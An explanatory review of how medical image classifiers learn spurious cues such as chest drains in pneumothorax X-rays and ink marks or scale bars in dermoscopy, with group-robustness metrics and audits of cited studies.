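# Spurious cues in medical images as tests of group robustness: chest drains, skin markings and hospital marks

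## How a classifier learns the wrong cue, and how groups reveal it

An image classifier is a program that learns to sort pictures into categories from examples that people have already labelled. In medicine the categories are usually diagnoses, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The classifier is given only pixels and labels, with no description of the disease, so it can use anything in the image that correlates with the label. For example, patients with a collapsed lung often already have a drain in the chest when the X-ray is taken. Dermatologists draw in ink around moles that worry them. Hospitals put their own lettering and metal markers on their X-rays, and pneumonia is much more common at some hospitals than at others.

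The drain, the ink and the lettering are all spurious cues, which are image features that predict the label in the training data but are not themselves evidence of the disease. Researchers in different fields also call them shortcuts, confounders or Clever Hans features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals. To test whether a classifier depends on such a cue, researchers group the images by diagnosis and cue, then check how well it performs in each group. A classifier that performs well in every group has group robustness.

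### Four groups of X-rays

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and threaten the patient's life. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, give drain counts for 4,758 images from the public SIIM-ACR collection. They had balanced this set so that exactly half the images show a pneumothorax. We can use the counts to work out how well a classifier could detect pneumothorax by looking for the drain and ignoring the lungs.

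| Group | Images | Answer of the rule "drain means pneumothorax" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 1,753 | Pneumothorax | 100% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 626 | No pneumothorax | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 266 | Pneumothorax | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 2,113 | No pneumothorax | 100% |

The rule is right on 3,866 of the 4,758 images, about 81%. On the other 892 it is wrong every time.

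A group, then, is all the images that share the same label *y* and the same cue value *a*. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write it as g = (y, a). Two labels and two cue values make four groups. The minority groups are the ones in which the usual link between cue and label breaks, here the 626 undrained patients with a pneumothorax and the 266 drained patients without one. If n is the number of images and n_g the number in group g, then:

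Acc(g) = (correct answers in g) / n_g

Overall accuracy = Σ_g (n_g / n) × Acc(g)

Worst-group accuracy = the smallest Acc(g) over all groups g

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so a classifier can get every image in a small group wrong while lowering overall accuracy only slightly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, regardless of that group's size. The drain rule has an overall accuracy of 81% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

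Most classifiers produce a score s(x) for each image x instead of a flat yes or no, and medical papers usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random positive image x⁺ scores above a random negative one x⁻, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)) + ½ P(s(x⁺) = s(x⁻))

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that images with pneumothorax tend to score lower than images without it. If the score is 1 for a drain and 0 for none, the AUC over the whole SIIM-ACR subset is 0.81, but this figure depends on which images are compared. The AUC is 1 between drained patients with pneumothorax and undrained patients without it, but 0 between the two minority groups, undrained patients with pneumothorax and drained patients without it.

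Li and colleagues also sorted the positive images by the size of the air pocket. Drains appear in 77% of the quarter with the smallest pockets, where the disease is hardest to see, and in 71% of the quarter with the largest. The reason may be that a working drain has already let most of the air out.

### Why training settles on the drain

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model f that makes the average loss over the training images as small as possible:

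minimise (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

The loss ℓ penalizes wrong answers, more heavily when the model was confident, and doesn't take into account the reason for an answer. A common choice of ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. On a balanced set, a model with no information does best by answering 50% every time, for an average loss of 0.69. In the SIIM-ACR subset, 87% of the images with a drain show a pneumothorax, against 23% of those without. A model that sees only whether there is a drain can output these two percentages and reduce the loss to 0.47, almost a third lower, without using any information from the lungs.

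Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group of images that share a cue value, so that its probabilities match the disease frequencies observed in that group. The model therefore learns separate disease rates for patients with and without chest drains. If it is then used where the two rates are equal, it will overestimate the probability of disease in patients with drains and underestimate it in the rest.

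Even a statistically ideal classifier would make some use of a cue that correlates with the label, but neural networks rely on easily extracted cues more than the ideal classifier would. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures this excess reliance. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). The experiments used artificial data with two features. The harder one indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how reliable the easier one was and how strongly it showed in the input. When the two were equally reliable, networks preferred the one that showed more strongly. When the difference in strength was large enough, they preferred it even if it was less reliable. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but a single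 hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

They then repeated the experiment with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. They did not test X-rays, but the result may be relevant there, because a drain is a conspicuous tube, while a small pneumothorax may show only as a faint line at the edge of the lung.

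A classifier may rely on a shortcut even when the images contain a perfectly reliable sign of disease. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a simple linear task in which one feature predicted the label perfectly, yet the trained model depended more on the shortcut. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck. The paper attributes the result to the tendency of ordinary training to find the solution with the widest margin between the classes. The model used the shortcut for the images where it worked and overfitted to the rest, in effect memorising them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a cue faster than the real feature if the cue is strong enough and agrees with the label often enough.

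Whether more data would cure this depends on the cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With N training images, a rule p costs

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A crude cue has a small L and a large D. The more complicated correct rule becomes the cheaper of the two once

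N > (L_correct − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_correct)

Up to this point more data helps. Beyond it there can be a second crossing, where there is enough data to learn a still more complicated rule that infers each image's source and uses that too. In experiments on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, networks followed the predicted sequence. If the theory carries over to radiology, a very large collection would protect against simple cues such as a drain better than against the subtle image style of a particular hospital. But this extrapolates from digits, and the drain may carry real statistical information at any sample size.

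### Why the usual test does not show it

Classifiers are usually tested on a random part of the data set aside before training. Because the split is random, the test data has the same regularities as the training data, including the spurious ones. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position. A network that relied on shape, position or the number of white pixels would have done well on the first test, so the score could not show which cue the network had learned.

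Developers also use a held-out validation sample to choose between models and settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that these samples often contain the same spurious link as the training set. Developers can then end up favouring models that rely on the cue.

Splitting the test set by cue reveals the problem. Kina and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121, a network common in X-ray research, on 2,307 images, about three quarters of which followed the usual pairing of drain and pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pairing and 0.226 on those that reversed it. In the reversed images, the network mostly ranked drained patients without a pneumothorax above undrained patients with one. The test set had only 100 images, but the results varied little across ten training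 runs.

### Where the images and labels come from

Much of this research uses the same few public image collections, and most of their diagnostic labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients from the US National Institutes of Health. For its first version, described in *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) searched the reports for disease names and used grammatical rules to discard negated or doubtful mentions. In a set of reports that annotators had marked by hand, 94% of the resulting pneumothorax labels were correct. This test checked the labels only against the reports, and *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* warns that some of the roughly 5,300 images labelled with pneumothorax show none. Wang and colleagues also print a sample report for a patient who has a chest drain but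 no pneumothorax and so belongs to a minority group.

SIIM-ACR is a subset of ChestX-ray14. According to *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation*, radiologists from two professional societies prepared it and marked the area of each pneumothorax. An image is labeled positive if it has such a marking, so the label depends on someone having looked at the image.

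Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built *CheXpert* from 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, and wrote a rule-based program to extract 14 labels from the reports. One label, "Support Devices", is positive for 56% of the studies. It groups drains with pacemakers and other hardware, so it can't be used to identify which X-rays show drains.

MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, labelled them with two programs that extract labels from radiology reports, one of them CheXpert's. They removed dates and patient identifiers from the images, but reviewers still found text that gave the location within the hospital, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit, and a classifier can detect this text too.

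PadChest holds more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients from a hospital near Alicante, Spain. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those labels labelled the rest. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) lists tubes and catheters among the features that models learn to use in place of real signs of disease.

The skin images come mostly from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which collects close-up photographs of moles and other lesions from many clinics. A biopsy usually confirms the cancer labels, while many of the benign labels are based on expert judgement or follow-up.

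### How medical cues differ from birds on backgrounds

The best-known test of group robustness, Waterbirds, uses pictures of birds rather than medical images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but 60.0% in the worst of the four groups, which are the combinations of bird type and background.

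With pasted birds, the experimenters can set how strongly bird and background are linked, and they filled the rare groups in the test set by making more pictures. The bird and background are otherwise unrelated. Medical cues come from clinical work, so the patients in a minority group may differ from the others in more than the cue. An undrained pneumothorax, for example, may be newer than a drained one or look different on the X-ray. A low score in that group can therefore reflect the missing drain, a harder case, or both.

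Group labels are also hard to obtain. Sagawa and colleagues knew the background of every image because they had chosen it. In a hospital collection, somebody has to check the images for the drain, ink or lettering, or train another program to do it, and that program makes errors too. Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available in practice. They also found that validation sets with very few minority images made the choice of model and settings unreliable.

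Finally, mistakes on medical images can harm patients, unlike mistakes in identifying birds. In the SIIM-ACR subset, the drain rule has zero accuracy in both minority groups, and worst-group accuracy gives the two failures equal weight. The rule produces 266 false alarms for patients who already have a drain and are under treatment, and it misses 626 pneumothoraces in patients with no drain, some of whom may still need one.

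## Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

The radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) found the chest-drain problem while checking whether labels in samples of ChestX-ray14 matched the X-rays, as reported in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. About 80% of the images labelled "pneumothorax" showed a chest drain. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the drain had worked, so it is debatable whether the cue or the label is at fault. Either way, a model could score well on this class by recognising drains.

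### An audit of missed cases

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues then examined a trained model. They use the term "hidden stratification" when a class contains visually distinct subsets that nobody has labelled. A model can score poorly on one of these subsets without anyone noticing.

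They describe three ways to find such subsets. In one, schema completion, experts list the subsets that matter in advance and label them in the test images. When the team tested a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 this way, it caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. The method finds only subsets the experts thought of, and their list goes out of date when new treatments leave new traces in the images.

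In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This needs less labelling and can reveal subsets that nobody expected, but someone has to notice the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon add in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that only fairly large effects will stand out in the number of images a person can read. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups the images by the model's internal features, and a person inspects the groups with the most errors.

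A radiologist found the drain problem while auditing a DenseNet-121 that reproduced CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier from 2017. The radiologist reviewed the model's false alarms and missed cases, and saw that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and the team measured the model's performance on each group. The sensitivities come from the fuller version of the paper, which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues published in 2020.

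| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

Even when the threshold was so low that the model wrongly flagged half of the patients without a pneumothorax, it missed 15% of the cases without a chest drain and 1% of those with one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 and found the same pattern.

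The 2019 team also checked whether a program could have found the subset of images without drains. They took the network's features for every pneumothorax image in the test set and divided them into two to five clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters whose error rates differed most, ignoring any with 100 images or fewer. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

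Clustering worked less well on X-rays of arms and hands. The two clusters held nearly equal shares of images with metal implants, 29% and 26%, although implants were much easier for the model to detect than other abnormalities. The clusters are also unlabelled, so someone still has to look at the images and recognise what they have in common.

The figure of 80% for drains in the test set is probably too high. If the team compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC must be an average of the two group AUCs, weighted by the share w of pneumothorax images with a drain:

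0.87 = w × 0.94 + (1 − w) × 0.77

This gives w ≈ 0.59, and the same calculation with the sensitivities gives 0.64. These values agree with a later count in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), which lists drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the official test set, or 63%. Drained patients are still the majority, so they dominate the overall score.

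### Is the cue missing, or is the case harder?

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, because undrained cases may be harder for other reasons. The 2020 paper acknowledges that radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces, and that this may exaggerate the gap. Undrained cases are also less common, so the model had fewer to learn from. When the same team removed three quarters of the mountain pictures from the training set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%.

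Wrong labels could matter even more. In Oakden-Rayner's first review, 90% of the pneumothorax labels matched the image, but only 60% of those on undrained images did. Suppose that a perfect detector faced a group like this. It would rank the 60% with a real pneumothorax above every negative image. The other 40% look like negatives, so it would rank them above a random negative only half the time:

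AUC = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

The actual model scored 0.77, so label errors alone could explain most of its shortfall in this group. However, the 60% figure comes from a small sample of 50 pneumothorax images that Oakden-Rayner relabelled, of which only about ten would have had no drain.

Better evidence comes from a hospital in Munich, where Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues (2020) collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs for *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*. Annotators labelled the images by eye rather than from reports, recording whether each showed a pneumothorax, how wide the gap was between lung and chest wall, and whether there was a drain. Two medical students did most of this work, and a radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases. The team then tested two models trained on public datasets, one of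 them a version of CheXNet.

CheXNet detected larger pneumothoraces better, with an AUC of 0.722 for gaps under 1 cm and 0.818 for gaps over 2 cm. But size can't explain much of the difference between drained and undrained patients, because drains were about equally common at every size. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) reports the share of patients with drains at each size. It also gives CheXNet's results on the hardest comparison, between patients with a pneumothorax but no drain and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax.

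| Width of the gap | Pneumothorax images with a drain | AUC, undrained pneumothorax against drained patients without one |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 72% | 0.593 |
| 1 to 2 cm | 76% | 0.483 |
| Over 2 cm | 72% | 0.550 |

Only the first of these AUCs is reliably above 0.5. In the opposite comparison, between patients with a drained pneumothorax and patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, the AUC for the largest gaps was 0.875.

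An AUC near 0.5 doesn't mean here that the model got nothing from the lungs. A model that looked only at drains would score 0 on the hard comparison. Instead, the evidence from the lungs and the evidence from the drain roughly cancelled out. We can estimate how much each one counted with a simple model. Suppose that a large pneumothorax raises the score by δ standard deviations and a drain raises it by b, and that scores follow normal distributions of equal spread. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

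Drained pneumothorax against undrained negatives: AUC = Φ((δ + b) / √2)

Undrained pneumothorax against drained negatives: AUC = Φ((δ − b) / √2)

The observed values of 0.875 and 0.550 give δ ≈ 0.90 and b ≈ 0.72. On these assumptions, a drain moved the score almost as much as a gap of more than 2 cm. Some of b may be due to things that accompany drains, such as other tubes and wires, which the annotators did not record.

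Cases without drains were not too hard for people to read, either. Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency unit, none of which showed tubes or other foreign material. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.889 in the original CheXNet publication. On the same images, three radiology residents together reached 0.964, and three residents from other specialties reached 0.837. A change of hospital can also lower a model's scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because CheXNet's AUC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) was 0.897 on these images, slightly above its original 0.864.

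### Drains and the gap between men and women

Reliance on drains can also look like a difference between groups of patients. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers detect some diseases better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Researchers had already tested one plausible anatomical cause, breast shadows, and dismissed it.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for the cause with a more refined version of the clustering approach. They trained a ResNet-50 on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, and grouped its features separately for patients with and without pneumothorax. They then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the label y, which is 1 or 0:

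Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

The best and worst clusters differed in how many drains they contained, so the researchers compared the model's output on images with and without drains. The model gave a higher probability of pneumothorax to images with drains, in men and women and in both collections. It did so even for patients without a pneumothorax. This is stronger evidence that the model relies on drains than a low score on undrained cases, because the difficulty of spotting a small pneumothorax can't explain a higher probability in patients who have none.

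Drains were also more common in men than in women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so a model that reacts to drains should raise more false alarms among men. Among CheXpert patients with a pneumothorax, about 50% of each sex had a drain. In ChestX-ray14, the difference was instead among patients with a pneumothorax, where 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain.

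On CheXpert test sets with the natural mix of drains, the model's AUC differed between men and women (p < 0.001). When the researchers made the share of drains equal for both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains explain most of the gap. This is plausible, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the gap was zero, and the clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. The drain labels came partly from non-experts, and the CheXpert labellers had discarded images they could not agree on.

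The same search identified electrocardiogram wires as a new candidate cue for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Among the images with atelectasis that the team sampled, the wires appeared in 99% of those in the best cluster and 50% of those in the worst. Among images without atelectasis, the figures were 10% and 95%.

### Large pretrained models

The models described so far all learned to detect disease from one or two labelled collections. Newer systems often start from an encoder, a large network that has already learned to turn images into numerical features, sometimes from millions of images paired with text. This broader training has not removed the link between drains and pneumothorax, although one might expect it to weaken that link.

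Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had been trained to match X-rays with text. They gave the models no further training, and measured whether each image was closer to the phrase for pneumothorax or to "Chest No Findings". Five of the six did better when the pneumothorax patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it was no better than guessing at pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR.

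Li and colleagues looked more closely at small pneumothoraces, using the SIIM-ACR subset for which they had counted drains. They compared eight pretrained encoders. Six had medical images in their pretraining data, while DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were general-purpose models. They first froze each encoder and trained only a linear layer on its output. Then they fine-tuned the whole model, with a much lower learning rate for the encoder so that it would keep most of what it had learned. For comparison, they also trained a ninth network, SegFormer, from scratch.

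With the encoders frozen, the AUC over all test images ranged from 0.870 for DINOv2 to 0.964 for Ark+, which was trained on the labels of many public X-ray collections. The researchers then selected the quarter of pneumothoraces with the smallest marked areas, 457 with a drain and 138 without. The table gives each group's median sensitivity over five test folds.

| Model | Drain, frozen | Drain, fine-tuned | No drain, frozen | No drain, fine-tuned |
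|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 93.9% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| BiomedCLIP | 83.7% | 85.9% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| CheXagent | 93.3% | 93.3% | 52.0% | 44.8% |
| MedImageInsight | 96.7% | 96.4% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| MedSigLIP | 95.6% | 95.6% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| RAD-DINO | 93.5% | 94.4% | 51.7% | 37.9% |
| DINOv2 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 86.7% | 94.4% | 44.0% | 37.9% |
| SegFormer (from scratch) | – | 91.1% | – | 46.4% |

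Every model detected most of the small pneumothoraces with a drain, but before fine-tuning they detected only about half of those without one. Medical pretraining improved the overall AUC but helped little with the undrained cases, on which the frozen DINOv2 had the highest sensitivity. CheXagent missed about half of the undrained cases even though its pretraining data included SIIM-ACR images.

Fine-tuning significantly improved results on cases without drains for only two models, MedImageInsight and Ark+. The median fell for the other six, but not significantly for any of them. These figures are imprecise because each fold contained only about 28 small cases without drains. For example, the 95% interval for MedImageInsight after fine-tuning runs from 59% to 82%.

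Li and colleagues say the frozen models did no better than random guessing on pneumothoraces without drains, which probably overstates the failure. Random guessing with a sensitivity of 50% would also raise false alarms on 50% of the patients without a pneumothorax. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but a model with an AUC of 0.96 on a balanced set is unlikely to have one that high. The models probably did recognise some of the small undrained pneumothoraces, though they missed far more of them than of the drained ones.

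This comparison avoids some of the problems with the 2019 result. Radiologists had marked the area of each pneumothorax, so wrong labels are less of a concern. Both groups were drawn from the same range of pneumothorax sizes, and the drain counts by size showed that undrained patients in this collection did not generally have smaller air pockets.

The researchers also trained the models to outline the pneumothorax, a task called segmentation, which gives a further check on difficulty. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted area A with the radiologists' area B:

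Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Scores range from 0, for an outline with no overlap, to 1, for a perfect outline. All the models scored poorly on small pneumothoraces, with or without a drain. SegFormer did best on images without a drain, scoring 0.308, and scored 0.248 on those with one. The best score across pneumothoraces of all sizes was 0.478, whereas every fine-tuned encoder scored above 0.9 when outlining the heart.

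SegFormer and all eight fine-tuned encoders outlined the pneumothorax better in images without a drain, though often only slightly. If the undrained cases had been much harder to see, the outlines should have been worse, so this suggests that the large gap in detection comes mainly from the drain. The evidence is not conclusive, because the segmentation models were trained only on images with a pneumothorax and so learned to locate the air but not to detect whether any was present.

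Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in August 2026. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, one of the six models Sourget and colleagues had tested. On ChestX-ray14, its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, they appear to have compared drained patients only with drained patients, and undrained only with undrained. A drain can't help separate patients who all have one, so even a model that relied on drains could show a small gap in this test. If anything, the result suggests that the undrained cases were only slightly harder to read. A program produced the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and these labels were unreliable. The researchers inspected five images, and in three of them the program had missed a drain.

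Unlike some other systems, the commercial one that Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* still performed well on patients without drains. But newly built models can still rely on drains. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build a pneumothorax classifier, and at first 40% of its false alarms were on images with drains. If drains had played no part, the figure would have been about 16%. After a clinician advised it about the problem, the agent reduced the figure to 19%. The finished model detected 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain and 55% in patients with one. Once the model relied less on drains, pneumothoraces were harder to detect in the patients who had them, perhaps because treatment had already begun to re-expand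 their lungs.

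## Rulers, ink markings and plasters in skin-lesion images

Rulers and ink appear in skin photographs when a clinician suspects cancer but nobody has confirmed it, whereas a chest drain appears on an X-ray after doctors have found and treated the disease. Dermatologists measure worrying moles because melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, is usually more than 6 mm across. They also draw dots or circles in ink to show where to take a biopsy.

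Most images used to train skin classifiers come from dermoscopy. The clinician examines the skin through a dermoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own light, which reveals structures below the surface. According to *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions* (Weber, Tschandl and colleagues, 2018), dermoscopy improves diagnosis compared with the unaided eye, especially for early melanoma. The photographs are close-ups, so a ruler or an ink mark can take up a large part of the frame. The round lens often adds dark corners or a black border.

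Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found rulers in 3,445 (14%) of the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 collection, ink in 621 (2%) and dark borders in 9,187 (36%). They did not split these counts by diagnosis, so the counts don't show whether these objects predict cancer.

Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) had already noted in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their classifier labelled images malignant more often when they contained rulers.

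But a higher score for images with rulers doesn't prove that a classifier uses the ruler. If clinicians measure the lesions that look most dangerous, a classifier that ignored rulers would give those lesions higher scores too.

### The same lesions with and without ink

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the object and leave the lesion alone. Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg did this with ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without markings from a violet surgical pen, then cropped the marked images by hand to remove the ink.

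They ran all three sets through a neural network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device for the European market. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas it detected, and specificity is the share of benign moles it classified as benign. The last column is calculated from the specificity.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | False alarms among 107 moles |
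|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, which added 41 false alarms and pushed the one melanoma that the network had missed over the threshold. The sensitivities are imprecise because there were only 23 melanomas (the 95% interval for unmarked images runs from 79% to 99%), but the fall in specificity is far too large to be due to chance.

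This paired design is stronger evidence than a comparison of different patients. For each lesion i, the effect of the ink is

s(x_i with ink) − s(x_i without ink)

The lesion, the patient's skin and the true diagnosis are the same in both terms, so they cannot explain the difference. With chest drains, however, drained and undrained patients were different people, so researchers had to ask whether one group was harder to diagnose. Angle or lighting may have differed slightly between the two photographs of a lesion, but this is unlikely to have raised the scores so consistently.

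The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Every lesion in the marked set had ink, so the scores of moles and melanomas rose together and their order changed little. In a clinic, some lesions have ink and others don't. We can estimate the effect of such a mixture with the simple model used earlier for CheXNet, in which the disease raises the score by δ standard deviations and the cue raises it by b. The unmarked AUC gives δ, and the fall in specificity gives b. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations:

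δ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.969) ≈ 2.64

b = Φ⁻¹(0.841) − Φ⁻¹(0.458) ≈ 1.10

Unmarked melanomas against marked moles: AUC = Φ((δ − b) / √2) ≈ 0.86

On these assumptions, ink counted for less than half as much as the melanoma itself. CheXNet depended more heavily on drains, which counted for almost as much as a large pneumothorax. The network could still recognise melanomas in images with ink, but its fixed threshold no longer worked on them.

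The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than even the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something near the edges of the unmarked images may also have been raising scores. But cropping also makes the lesion larger in the frame, which could have reduced false alarms on its own.

The researchers suggest that the network's training images may have shown ink mostly beside melanomas. Ink does provide some information, since it shows that a clinician was worried. But a clinician who consults the network wants a second opinion, and a score raised by the ink partly repeats the first opinion.

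### Six scale bars

The Heidelberg group next tested rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021). They again used images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, but this time they digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers, making six versions of each image. The rest of the image stayed the same, so the versions were even more closely matched than those in the ink study. The network was Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product trained on more than 150,000 images.

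Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six scale bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst bar, the network classified all 107 benign moles as melanomas. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any bar.

Two bars also lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. At 0.520 the network could barely distinguish melanomas from moles, so a better threshold would not have been enough to fix the problem. This effect was more severe than any caused by the ink.

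The differences between the bars complicate tests of group robustness. A label that records only "ruler" or "no ruler", as in the ISIC labels used for *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), puts all six designs in one group. An average over that group could hide a bar that makes the network useless.

### Predictions without a lesion

The Heidelberg studies each tested one suspect object. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, instead measured how much a network could learn from everything except the lesion. They used 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They trained an Inception-v4 network on the full images and then on three versions with less and less medical information:

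1. They blacked out the inside of the lesion but left its outline visible.
2. They covered the whole lesion with a black box, which hid the shape of its border.
3. They enlarged the box to at least 250 × 250 pixels in an image of 299 × 299, to hide the lesion's size as well. A box of that size covers 70% of the image.

They tested each network on images altered in the same way as its training images. The AUC fell as they removed more of the image, but it stayed above 0.67 even with the largest boxes. It also stayed well above chance when they trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, so the two collections seem to share some of the cues. As a check, they trained a network on completely black images, and it scored 0.50.

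The comparison figure of 0.67 is the AUC that 157 German dermatologists reached in an earlier study. This comparison makes the result sound more dramatic than it is, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and, unlike the network, had not trained on the collection and its regularities. It is fairer to compare the result with the chance level of 0.50.

The Atlas also grades its lesions by how hard they are to diagnose. On the hardest ones, hiding the lesion made no difference to the network's score, which was above chance throughout. Bissoto and colleagues think the network was probably relying on traces of how the images were taken.

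The blacked-out images may still have contained some medical information. When a lesion was too big for the 250-pixel square, Bissoto and colleagues kept its larger box, so the size of the black area still showed which lesions were largest. The surrounding skin could also contain clues such as sun damage, although they think it unlikely that the skin held useful information. They left the search for the exact cues to later work.

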